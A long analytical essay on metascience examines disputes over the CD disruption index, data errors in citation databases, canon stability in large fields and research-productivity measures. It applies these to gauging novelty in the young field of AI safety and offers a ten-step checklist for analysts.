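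Park and colleagues call the decline for papers large because it roughly equals the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a paper that won its author a Nobel Prize (0.131). But this comparison also casts doubt on the index, because a gap of 0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1 hardly separates some of the most celebrated discoveries in science from ordinary papers. They add that a rise of 0.082 would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, but that is because scores are so crowded that 43% of all papers lie within that small distance above the median. The statistical significance of the decline isn't very informative either, because with more than 20 million papers almost any difference is significant.

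Another of their tests is more persuasive. They ranked papers by SciSciNet's own scores, which exclude papers without references, and found that the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Measured the same way, international collaboration changed by 7.1 points and team size by 28. Missing reference lists cannot have caused the decline in scores, though longer reference lists might have.

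Park and colleagues also criticise SciSciNet, the database Holst and colleagues used as a substitute for the original data. In SciSciNet 23.1% of works score 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science, the commercial database behind Park and colleagues' main result. They say Holst and colleagues should have left out news items, editorials and the humanities, where SciSciNet lacks references for almost 70% of works. They also searched Web of Science for the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, and found 48. Web of Science had references for 45 of these, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. The 93% error rate is therefore weak evidence about the original data. However, Holst and colleagues also removed the papers that score 1 from the original Web of Science data, and nearly all of the decline disappeared there too.

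Park and colleagues object that excluding works with no recorded references removes real breakthroughs along with the errors. Several founding patents of biotechnology, including one on monoclonal antibodies, cite no earlier patents because there was little to cite. This is a reasonable argument for keeping works that really have no references, but someone has to check which ones those are.

The two sides also disagree about a test in which a computer swaps citations between papers at random while keeping the number that each paper gives and receives. Holst and colleagues found that average scores fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data, so the decline did not seem to depend on what people chose to cite. Park and colleagues answer that the shuffling effectively preserves the number of R papers. When they used a version of the index without R, scores fell in the real data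 and stayed flat in the shuffled data. But the shuffled scores stay close to 1, the maximum, in every year because hardly any papers in the shuffled data cite both a paper and one of its sources. They therefore can't be used to measure how much of the real decline comes from longer reference lists.

### What each side now claims

*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. The criticism's title is milder than it was in the preprint. It says that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline, whereas the preprint's title called them "the hidden drivers".

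The critics still make stronger claims in public than in their paper's title. In a press release from VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, his colleague Vincent Ginis says that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

In their published reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) maintain that the decline is real. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline is large and statistically significant even with the critics' dataset, measure, exclusion rules and model. It also says that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, including obituaries, book reviews and children's books.

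| Point in dispute | Holst and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after correction | Almost none of the decline reported in 2023 | A large decline |
| Works with no recorded references | Exclude them, because most are errors | Keep them after removing items that are not research, because some are pioneering |
| SciSciNet | A fair substitute for the original data | Too many missing references and too many items that are not research |
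| The critics' own test on Web of Science | It confirms the criticism | They reconstructed the original data improperly |

The last row comes from The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, which quotes both sides. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because, as Curry and Waltman point out, the Web of Science licence prevented Park and his coauthors from sharing all their data. The critics have since published a further reply online. Writing in *Meta Morsels 3* in late October, Curry (2026) still considered the dispute unresolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

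The two sides' estimates differ less than their language suggests. With the extra variable, papers' scores fall by 0.04 in the critics' own model and by 0.08 in Park's. Average scores probably did decline, but the 90% figure is not a sound measure of how much less original science has become.

### Growing literatures and missing early records

Even without errors, scores can fall because there is more to cite. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that "citation inflation", the growth in the number of papers and in the references they contain, should lower the average score over time.

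The effect can be strong. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has an independent 5% chance of also citing each of its sources. If the paper has 10 sources, the chance that a citing author uses none of them is 0.95^10, or 60%, and the expected score, ignoring the R papers, is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If the paper has 40 sources, the chance falls to 0.95^40, or 13%, and the expected score is −0.74. The score changes from fairly disruptive to strongly consolidating even though the chance of citing each source is still 5%.

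Petersen and colleagues studied 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after such adjustments, the remaining trend was no larger than noise. According to The Economist, they think disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues reply that the steepest decline came before 1990, and that the sample may have missed disruptive work because it excluded papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations. Excluding the most cited papers does seem a weakness in a study of disruptiveness. The choice of period matters less for a field that hardly existed before 2000.

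It is unclear whether to adjust for longer reference lists, because the index doesn't show why authors cite more papers. The adjustment is right if they do so because software makes it easy or reviewers ask for it. But if their work builds on more predecessors, adjusting removes part of what the index is meant to measure.

*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) identifies a further problem with the patent results. The 2023 analysis that reported a decline in disruptiveness ignored citations to patents from before 1976. It could therefore count citations to only about four years of earlier patents for a patent from 1980, but 34 years for one from 2010. Macher and colleagues attribute 88% of the reported decline for patents to this cut-off. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents had recovered after 2008, especially in information technology.

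The same problem will arise if someone collects a young field's papers and calculates scores within that collection. The founders' papers will score close to 1 because their sources are in other fields and few of them are in the collection. Later papers will score lower because they cite the founders' papers, which are in the collection. The field will seem to have become less original as it grew, even if every paper was equally original.

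### What a high score means

Some critics would object to the CD index even if the data were perfect. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), for example, titled their paper *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They were responding to a paper in *Science* by Cui and colleagues, who found that researchers' work becomes less disruptive with academic age and linked this to the absence of mandatory retirement.

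The index accurately describes how people cite papers, but it can give the wrong impression of which papers introduced new ideas. A good review article can score highly despite containing no new findings, because later authors cite it instead of the papers it summarises. A paper that refutes a famous result can score badly because people who cite the refutation also cite the original.

A high score also doesn't show how long the displacement lasts. An Zeng and colleagues measured how far later work had in turn displaced highly disruptive papers. Their study, described by Wang (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*, covers 11 million papers by about 206,000 scientists with careers longer than 40 years. As these scientists aged, they became less likely to write a highly disruptive paper. But the chance that a paper was both disruptive and lasting rose from about 1% early in a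 career to about 2.2% after 40 years.

These results bear on the dilution claim because a growing field has many early-career researchers. If they write the more disruptive papers, an influx of newcomers should raise the average score. Wu and colleagues also list a study of 647,000 physics papers in which newcomers' work was more disruptive than established researchers' work. Anyone who thinks newcomers dilute a field's originality would have to explain why the CD index suggests the reverse, or stop relying on it.

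The evidence on age also has weaknesses. Everyone in the study by Zeng and colleagues stayed in research for four decades, which most newcomers to a young field will not do. Balazs Aczel, a psychologist quoted by Wang, points out that a young researcher with a bold idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper, so readers can't tell from the author list whose idea it was. Well-known scientists also attract more citations and press coverage, which could keep their papers prominent for longer.

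In an interview that Curry quotes, Funk himself calls citations a widely used proxy for ideas and says he would welcome measures that don't rely on them.

### Other measures of novelty

Displacing older work is only one way a paper can be new, and the CD index needs years of later citations to detect displacement. Other measures can score a paper on the day it appears, because they compare it only with earlier work.

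| Measure | What counts as new | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CD index | Later authors cite the paper without its sources | Rewards reviews and incomplete records |
| Unusual combinations of sources | The reference list pairs journals or papers that authors rarely cite together | Rewards odd references that play no part in the argument |
| New words or phrases | The text contains terms, or pairs of terms, that no earlier paper used | Rewards new names for old ideas |
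| Distance between text embeddings | The text is unlike earlier texts in overall meaning | Rewards unusual topics and styles, and misses a small change that matters |

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical combinations and scientific impact*, developed a measure of the second kind. They compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists with how often it would appear if citations were shuffled. The papers most likely to become highly cited had mostly conventional pairs of journals and a few very unusual ones. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, counted pairs of journals that nobody had cited together before. Papers with many such pairs took longer to gain recognition. A funder who judges a field's newest work by its early citations may therefore undervalue the most original papers.

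An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. An analyst can score a new paper by how far its embedding is from those of the most similar earlier papers. This method works on forum posts as well as journal articles, and doesn't need a reference list. But the model's training affects which differences between texts the embeddings reflect. A model trained mostly on general writing may give similar embeddings to two opposed theories of AI deception because they share a subject and vocabulary.

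All these measures tend to fall as a literature grows, even if people remain just as inventive. A collection's vocabulary usually grows more slowly than the collection does. If it grows with the square root of the number of papers, and a field's first 100 papers use 1,000 different words, its first 10,000 papers will use 10,000. The first 100 papers would then introduce an average of ten new words each, and the next 9,900 fewer than one each. Measures based on embeddings also tend to fall, because a new paper is more likely to have a close neighbour when there are more earlier papers. If papers were scattered evenly in a space of ten dimensions, a tenfold increase in their number would reduce the typical distance to the nearest one by about a fifth.

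With samples of constant size, growth in the number of papers cannot mechanically lower the result. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science*, counted the different phrases in the titles of a fixed number of articles from each period in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She found that the range of topics did not always expand when the number of publications did. Her method doesn't measure whether the topics were important.

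Most published studies have found a decline in disruptiveness. Wu and colleagues report this for the large majority of the 105 studies they covered. Bowen and colleagues, for example, used the text of US patents and found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies found that disruptiveness had declined in car models, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints.

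This is weaker support than a reader might assume from the number 105. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the inventory's authors, who found the studies by searching for work that cites four papers central to research on the index. Many of the studies apply similar formulas to the same few databases, so they may repeat the same errors. Measures that don't use citations aren't affected by missing reference lists, but early records may still distort them. In the study of phones, a company's first products scored highest. The first phones in any database have few earlier phones there to resemble, just as the first papers in a collection have few earlier papers there to cite.

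The inventory also leaves out most research on novelty in the other senses. Its authors say that many of those studies find similar declines, but did not count them. So the measures probably agree more often than not about the direction of the trend in science as a whole, but nobody has shown that they agree about its size or rank the same papers as new.

Young fields are among the exceptions. Tang and colleagues found that the disruptiveness of AI research rose after 2014, and another team found a rise after 2010 in economics papers related to machine learning. Both rises came during rapid growth, when the dilution claim predicts a fall. But Cao and Cai found a decline over two decades in nearly all kinds of AI patents. Newer methods may have displaced older ones in AI research while companies mostly patented refinements. The findings could also differ because of the databases used.

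Comparing years can't separate the effect of a field's size from other changes over time. Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes, partly using a disruption score. Smaller teams tend to score higher than larger ones, so comparisons using this score must account for team size.

### A checklist for small, young fields

AI safety has nearly every feature that makes these measures unreliable. Much of its early work appeared on forums that citation databases don't cover, its records are short, and most of its papers are very recent. Before relying on a novelty score for a field like this, an analyst should take the following steps.

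1. **Rebuild the reference lists.** Take references from the documents themselves and count links in forum posts as citations. Look up at least 100 works with no recorded references and report how many really have none. If authors moved from forums to conferences as the field grew, their recorded references will have increased for that reason alone.

2. **Merge versions of the same work.** A forum post, a preprint and a conference paper may present one idea. Treat them as one item with the earliest date and combine their citations. Otherwise the conference paper will look like a copy of the post, and citations to the post will be missing from its score.

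3. **Include sources from outside the field.** The boundary of the field should decide which papers receive a score, but not which of their sources count. This keeps the founders from scoring near 1 just because they drew on philosophy or economics.

4. **Give every paper the same number of years to collect citations.** In October 2026, only papers from before October 2021 have five full years, so five-year scores can't yet say anything about AI safety's fastest growth, which came later. A two-year window reaches further but favours work that people noticed at once.

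5. **Set a minimum number of citations and show the uncertainty.** Ten later papers are too few if one reference can move the score from 0.1 to −0.1. Report the median and the spread as well as the mean, with and without works that have no references.

6. **Compare samples of equal size.** Draw the same number of papers from each year and compare them with the same number of earlier papers. Repeat the draw many times, because one sample of 30 papers may be unusual.

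7. **Report the number of highly novel papers as well as their share.** The number can rise while the share falls.

8. **Run the method where the answer is known.** Apply it to shuffled citations, and to a field of about the same age that hardly grew. If the score falls there too, growth in the field under study probably didn't cause the decline.

9. **Use at least two measures with different weaknesses, and choose them in advance.** A citation measure and a text measure make a better pair than two versions of the CD index. An analyst who tries ten measures and reports the steepest decline has found very little.

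10. **Ask people who know the field.** Show experts pairs of papers without names or dates, along with a short account of what researchers already knew when each appeared, and ask which one added the newer idea. In a field with a few hundred important papers this is affordable, and it can reveal whether a high score has anything to do with originality. Experts will recognise some famous papers, so their judgments of less-known ones deserve more weight.

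## Testing whether large fields keep citing the same papers

Growth could slow a field's progress even if its new papers were as original as its first ones, because readers with too much to read may overlook them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested this idea on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. Their data came from Web of Science, which sorts papers into 241 subjects such as oncology and applied physics. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year, so their results apply to community size only to the extent that more people write more papers.

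### Two mechanisms and six predictions

Chu and Evans argue that readers and reviewers with too many papers to read judge each one by the famous work it resembles, so a paper with an unfamiliar idea is harder to publish and finds fewer readers. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of well-known papers, which then gain more citations.

New ideas may also interfere with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains drop one at a time and the pile settles in between, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If grains drop quickly, many small slides run into one another and none spreads far. Similarly, an idea that passes from colleague to colleague needs time to reach a whole field, and in a crowded field other ideas compete for the same readers before it gets there.

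They derived six predictions about what happens when a field publishes many papers a year:

1. New citations go disproportionately to the papers that already have the most.
2. The list of most-cited papers changes little from year to year.
3. A new paper is less likely ever to join the canon, the small set of most-cited papers in the field.
4. The few papers that do join it rise quickly, without gradually gathering attention.
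5. A smaller share of new papers disrupts earlier work, and a larger share develops it.
6. A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

The data fitted all six. The table gives some of the fitted values. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the top 50 papers kept the same order the next year, and 0 would mean that one year's order was unrelated to the next year's.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
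|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year rank correlation of the 50 most-cited papers | 0.25 | not given | 0.74 |
| Median time to enter the most-cited 0.1%, for papers that ever do | 9 years | not given | under 1 year |
| Share of papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of papers with scores in the top 5% of the whole dataset | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of its papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the bottom half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In the largest fields, papers in the top 1% received as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just below them received about 17% fewer each year, so after five years they would receive about 40% as many per year as at the start.

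The larger field publishes more highly disruptive papers, even though they make up a smaller share of its output. 8.8% of 1,000 papers is 88, while 0.6% of 100,000 is 600, or about seven times as many from a hundred times the volume.

The times to enter the canon come from a straight line fitted only to papers from 1980. The predicted time falls by more than four years for each tenfold increase in field size and would be negative for a field with a million papers a year, so the line can't be exact for very large fields. A paper's quick rise into the canon isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, calls the study's hypothesis plausible but makes an exception for new tools that small laboratories can check for themselves, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. It predicts that new theories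 will have a much harder time.

### Separating size from age

Fields usually grow as they get older, so age could explain what looks like an effect of size. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also consider whether a young field might try many directions, settle on a fruitful canon and then grow because of it. They say they can't rule this out directly, but they doubt that any early canon could guide a field well for many decades.

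They can, however, compare each subject with itself at different sizes while adjusting for the year. Their regression for the top 50 papers has the form

rank correlation = subject's own level + 0.091 × log₁₀(papers that year) + 0.006 × year

Tenfold growth thus has about the same effect as 15 years of ageing. The estimate for size is nearly the same, at 0.090, after adjusting for each calendar year separately.

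The unadjusted values in the table imply a rise of about 0.245 for each tenfold increase in papers per year, nearly three times the adjusted estimate. Under the adjusted estimate, a field that grows from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year would gain 0.18 from size. The rest of the unadjusted rise of 0.49 would reflect the passage of time and differences between subjects.

Even 0.091 may be too high, because the regression assumes that every year of ageing has the same effect, while a field probably settles down more in its first decade than in its fifth. If young fields also grow fastest, its estimate of the effect of size will include some of that early settling. Chu and Evans have published the yearly figures for each subject, so anyone can try a more flexible adjustment for age without paying for Web of Science.

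Chu and Evans also looked at individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering. When the field was ten times as large, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% and about 2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when the author entered it. Because veterans changed their habits too, dilution by less able newcomers can't be the whole explanation, at least in this field.

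### Chance in small fields

Rankings in small fields also change more by chance, and adjusting for subject and year doesn't remove this effect. Suppose one paper averages five citations a year and another averages four, with random variation from year to year. The second paper will get more citations than the first in about 31% of years. If the averages are 500 and 400, this will happen less than once in a thousand years. The top 50 in a small field would therefore change more often even if its researchers were as attached to their favourite papers as researchers in a large field.

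The same chance variation affects how fast citations decay. Some papers rank at the top of a small field because of one lucky year, so their citations tend to fall the next year.

A list of 50 papers also covers a smaller share of a larger field's output. It covers 5% of a year's papers in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, but 0.05% in one that publishes 100,000. An analyst could reduce both problems by drawing the same number of citations at random from each field and year, and by ranking a fixed percentage of papers as well as a fixed number.

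### What a stable canon means

A field may still be progressing even if its canon is stable. A subject with 100,000 papers a year contains many specialties, and a list of its 50 most-cited papers has room for only one or two from each, so a revolution in one specialty might replace only a single entry. Chu and Evans reply that their subjects match the way journals, departments, reading lists and promotions divide up science, and that studying smaller units would require better methods of classifying papers. This match is a good reason to think the subjects are socially real, but it doesn't show whether progress happens at that level.

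Some canonical papers also provide methods rather than ideas. The most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes how to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists cite it because they used the method, and Chu and Evans concede that the field is hardly stagnant.

Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) raises the same objection, citing a 1951 paper on a protein test that topped a list of the hundred most-cited papers in science. It then rejects the objection for physics, because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods, and one of them helped its lead author win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. Analysts could settle the question for each field by removing methods papers from the top 50 and measuring the list's stability again.

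A field may also keep citing the same papers because they are right. Distinguishing this from stagnation would require reading some of the citing papers to see whether they apply the old results to new questions or revisit the original ones.

### How far to trust the disruption results

The last two predictions have the weakest support. The supplement has no regression that separates the effect of field size on disruption from the effect of time, and Chu and Evans took the disruption scores from an earlier study by Lingfei Wu and colleagues. Missing reference lists may also have inflated those scores, mostly in older records, from years when fields were smaller.

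By a rough calculation, about 41% of papers in small fields would need to have missing references for this fault alone to explain why 49% of them score above zero, compared with 13% in the largest fields. That seems far too many, since only 4.3% of works in Park and colleagues' Web of Science data scored 1 for any reason. But missing references in about 8% of small fields' papers would be enough to explain the whole fall in highly disruptive papers, from 8.8% to 0.6%.

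The growing length of reference lists is a more likely explanation for the fall in positive scores.

### Later evidence on concentration

Whether citations are becoming more concentrated depends heavily on whether uncited papers are counted. For example, suppose five papers have two citations each and five have none. If each uncited paper then gains one citation, citations become more equal across all ten papers but less equal among papers with at least one citation.

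*Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) measured citation concentration in Web of Science using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few papers have nearly all of them. Between 1980 and 2020, the coefficient fell by 5% to 8% when uncited papers were included. It rose by 4% to 7% when the study left those papers out and counted the citations in each year's reference lists. The share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010.

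Chu and Evans seem to have left out uncited papers. In their engineering example, the bottom half of papers received 43.7% of citations, which would be very unlikely if many of them had none. Their evidence for the first prediction may therefore result partly from this choice.

The two studies could still both be right. Kozlowski and colleagues counted only citations between papers at most ten years apart, while a field's canon can include much older work. Citations could become more evenly spread among recent papers while a few old ones remain the most cited.

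The longer record is evidence against the idea that size alone drives concentration. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) reports that in medicine and in the natural sciences and engineering, citations became more dispersed until the 1960s, more concentrated until about 1990, and more dispersed after that. The literature was growing during most of these reversals.

### Stable canons in narrower fields

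*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to replicating the result on canons. It covers 16 fields from 1980 to 2019, most of them narrower than Web of Science subjects. In every field, the list of the 50 most-cited papers came to change less from one year to the next. The papers that together received 80% of citations also became older, by almost five years on average in nearly all fields.

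Several of these fields were small. The cryptography collection averages about 2,000 papers a year and the grammar collection about 600. This weakens the objection that the canon only appears stable because the categories are broad. It also suggests that small fields can develop a stable canon.

Houssard and colleagues suspected that rapid growth was responsible, so they built a simulation in which only growth varied. New papers are added each year, and each of their references has an 80% chance of going to a work that already has citations. Among those works, one with twice as many citations is twice as likely to be chosen. Otherwise, the reference goes to a random recent paper with no citations. Papers that remain uncited for more than two years can no longer be cited.

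Literatures that grew faster had more concentrated citations and a more stable canon, even when they reached the same final size as slower-growing ones. When many papers appear at once, the citations available for unknown work are spread thinly among them, so each gets too few to catch up with the most-cited papers.

The simulation shows that fast growth can produce a stable canon even if readers' habits and the quality of papers don't change. Houssard and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how much of the real trend is due to growth. In the real data, the share of citations going to previously uncited papers fell slightly, so readers' habits may have changed too.

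### Where AI safety falls on the scale

With roughly 1,000 conference papers a year, AI safety is at the small end of Chu and Evans's scale. Their fitted values would predict that the field's most-cited papers change often and that about half of its papers have disruption scores above zero. If the field grew tenfold, the adjusted estimate implies that the rank correlation of its 50 most-cited papers would rise by only 0.09.

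But AI safety researchers also read the much larger literature on machine learning. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the study, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone accepted about 12,000 papers in 2025. At that size, the predicted rank correlation is about 0.5, and about a quarter of papers would have positive disruption scores. To decide which scale is more relevant, an analyst could measure what share of the references in AI safety papers go to other AI safety papers.

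The speed of AI safety's growth is more unusual than its size. Houssard and colleagues model the number of papers as growing in proportion to e^(αt), where t is time in years. The real fields they studied had α between 0.004 and 0.14, and their simulations went up to 0.5. The increase from 48 AI safety papers in 2022 to 744 in 2025 gives about 0.9. If speed is what matters, the field's early papers may have an unusually secure position. But that inference goes well beyond the range they tested, and experienced researchers who move into AI safety bring favourite papers of their own.

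The 50 most-cited papers would be a poor measure for the field's early years, because the field had fewer than 50 conference papers in 2022. The most-cited 5% of papers and forum posts would be more meaningful.

### Do larger literatures cover more topics?

A field whose members cite the same famous papers could still be spreading into new topics. Milojević measured this spread by counting the different phrases in samples of 10,000 title phrases, each drawn from about 3,000 articles. Over the periods she studied, the yearly number of papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while the number of different phrases per sample grew by a factor of only a few.

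The number of different phrases in a sample of 10,000 grew, which means that a typical batch of 3,000 papers covered more topics than before. The count could never have grown a thousandfold, because the sample can't contain more than 10,000 different phrases, so the contrast isn't evidence of narrowing.

Her results suggest that the number of papers doesn't drive variety. Physics output fell to a fifth during the Second World War without any loss of variety. Output stopped growing in the 1970s, yet variety increased faster than at any other time. By 2009, physics was publishing far more papers, but variety was growing more slowly than at any time in the previous 50 years. Computational linguistics is the field closest to AI with similar evidence. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) also found that the number of distinct concepts per sample in that field rose gradually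 while the number of papers grew exponentially.

Team size may matter more than field size. In physics and astronomy, Milojević found that papers by teams of ten covered 85% of the variety of an equally large sample from the whole field, and those by teams of about 60 covered 60%. In physics, papers with more than 100 authors covered only 35%. This may be partly because a large collaboration writes many papers about one experiment. A growing field that keeps forming small teams could avoid most of this loss of variety.

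### AI tools and the range of research

AI could narrow a field's topics even if the number of researchers stayed the same. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify 310,957 that used AI methods, from early machine learning to chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

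As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding and measured the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to its farthest member. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, and citations to AI papers were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 versus 0.690 for other papers. Of the explanations the researchers examined, data availability seemed to matter most, since AI papers clustered where data were plentiful.

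The comparison doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, probably resemble each other more than papers in general do. AI may also account for only part of the gain in individual output, since prolific authors are more likely to have at least one paper that uses it. Hao and colleagues found that the gain persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. They excluded computer science, so their figures don't directly cover AI safety.

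Evidence from the period since ChatGPT is mixed. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) covers 83 subfields and finds no clear sign that the range of knowledge that papers cite changed differently after 2022 in subfields that already used more AI. The estimated difference is close to zero, and its interval allows for slight narrowing or slight broadening.

More capable AI could reverse the effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar problems easier to work on, so scientists choose them more often, while sufficiently capable AI encourages more novel research.

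AI agents that propose research ideas have so far covered a narrower range than human researchers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with an equal number of human papers from the same research areas. The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out on average, and they were more alike than the human papers in 11 of 12 broad fields, all except mathematics. A field that relies more on such agents could therefore become narrower even if its number of researchers doesn't grow.

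## Comparing research effort with progress

Even a field whose members cite the same famous papers and crowd into a few topics may be making fast progress on its main problem. Economists test for this directly. They choose something they want research to improve, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip, and calculate

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the measure / effective number of researchers

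### Effort and progress in chips, crops and medicines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known use of this test. It counts effective researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of college graduates. A firm that spends $200 million when graduates earn $50,000 has 4,000 effective researchers. If spending and earnings both double, it still has 4,000. The count also includes equipment and support staff, because firms pay for them out of the same budget.

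This method exaggerates the growth in effort if the average graduate has become less able as more people go to college. The pay of an equally able graduate would then have risen faster than the average pay the method divides by. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeat the calculations in their *Online Appendix* (2019) with earnings that grow one percentage point faster each year. They also find that their series for the whole United States is very similar to a count of full-time-equivalent researchers.

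Chip density is the easiest case to work through. It has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. That is a continuous growth rate of (ln 2) / 2, or 35% a year. To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues added up R&D spending at more than 35 companies, using each company's share of patents in semiconductors to estimate how much of the spending was relevant. The effective number of researchers grew more than 18-fold. If its early level is 1, research productivity fell from

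0.35 / 1 = 0.35

to

0.35 / 18 = 0.019

This is a drop of 94% from 1971 to 2014, or 6.7% a year, so research productivity halved about every ten years. With the faster-growing earnings, it fell 5.8% a year, or about twelvefold in total.

The table gives the appendix's results calculated using the faster-growing earnings. Each crop has two figures because Bloom and colleagues counted the research on it both narrowly and broadly.

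| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Productivity of US farming | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% | 6.4 or 3.8 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% or −3.4% | 5.5 or 2.9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.1% or −2.3% | 5.7 or 2.6 |
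| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% | 1.8 or −1.7 |
| New medicines approved | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | none given |

Research productivity falls in nearly every case, usually by a large amount. The exception is cotton, where it rises or falls depending on which research one counts.

For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drug compounds that the US regulator approved each year. Without the adjustment to earnings, research effort rose ninefold and approvals per effective researcher fell to about a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. The size of the fall depends on the end year, because approvals per effective researcher had dropped to an eleventh of their 1970 level in 2007 and then partly recovered. The count also gives minor and major drugs equal weight.

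For that reason, Bloom and colleagues preferred to study particular diseases, measuring progress by falling death rates and effort by the number of medical papers on each disease. The paper count understates the growth in effort if papers now take more work than they used to.

### Is exponential growth the right standard?

The test treats progress as constant only if the measure grows by the same percentage each year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, asks "why should that be the benchmark?"

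An OECD essay on the dispute uses crop yields as an example. Suppose a constant number of researchers adds 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That is 1.5% growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but only 1% when it reaches 150. By the economists' test, research productivity has fallen by a third, although each researcher adds as many bushels as before. According to the essay, Bloom and colleagues chose their standard because long-standing models of economic growth describe steady percentage growth in income per person. That is a good reason to use it for a whole economy, but a weaker one for a single crop.

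The last column of the table helps to settle how much the choice matters. It comes from the equation

growth rate of A = constant × researchers × A^(−β)

where A is the level of the technology. When β is 0, a given number of researchers produces the same percentage growth however advanced the technology is. Multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute gain:

absolute gain in A per researcher = constant × A^(1−β)

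If β is 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, as in the bushels example. If β is above 1, even that amount shrinks over time.

The objection is therefore strong for chips, where β is only 0.2. Transistor density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and research productivity rose about 165,000-fold when measured in transistors added instead of percentage growth. But for the US economy, β is 2.5, so each doubling of productivity cuts the percentage gain per researcher by 82% and the absolute gain by 65%. Corn, soybeans and wheat also have values well above 1, so absolute gains per researcher fall for them too. The figures for medicines don't depend on the choice between percentage and absolute gains, because Bloom and colleagues counted approvals.

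### Fewer ideas or less growth from each idea

The ratio can fall even if researchers have as many good ideas as ever, because regulation or weak competition can slow an economy's growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two possibilities. They matched US patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 to test whether firms get fewer patents per dollar of R&D and whether patents still go together with growth.

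Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did breakthrough patents. Earlier economists had seen a decline partly because they studied publicly traded firms, whose share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. A firm that doubled its R&D spending obtained about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more by 2016, although these estimates don't prove that the spending caused the additional patents.

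Firms could file more patents without having more ideas, just as researchers could with papers. Fort and colleagues reasonably respond that if patents had come to contain fewer ideas, firms whose patent counts grew quickly should have gained less in sales per worker than such firms used to, and they didn't. Instead, the part of firms' growth that their own patents could not predict weakened. One possible reason is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. In that case, research would have become less valuable to society even though each firm's own laboratory worked as well as before.

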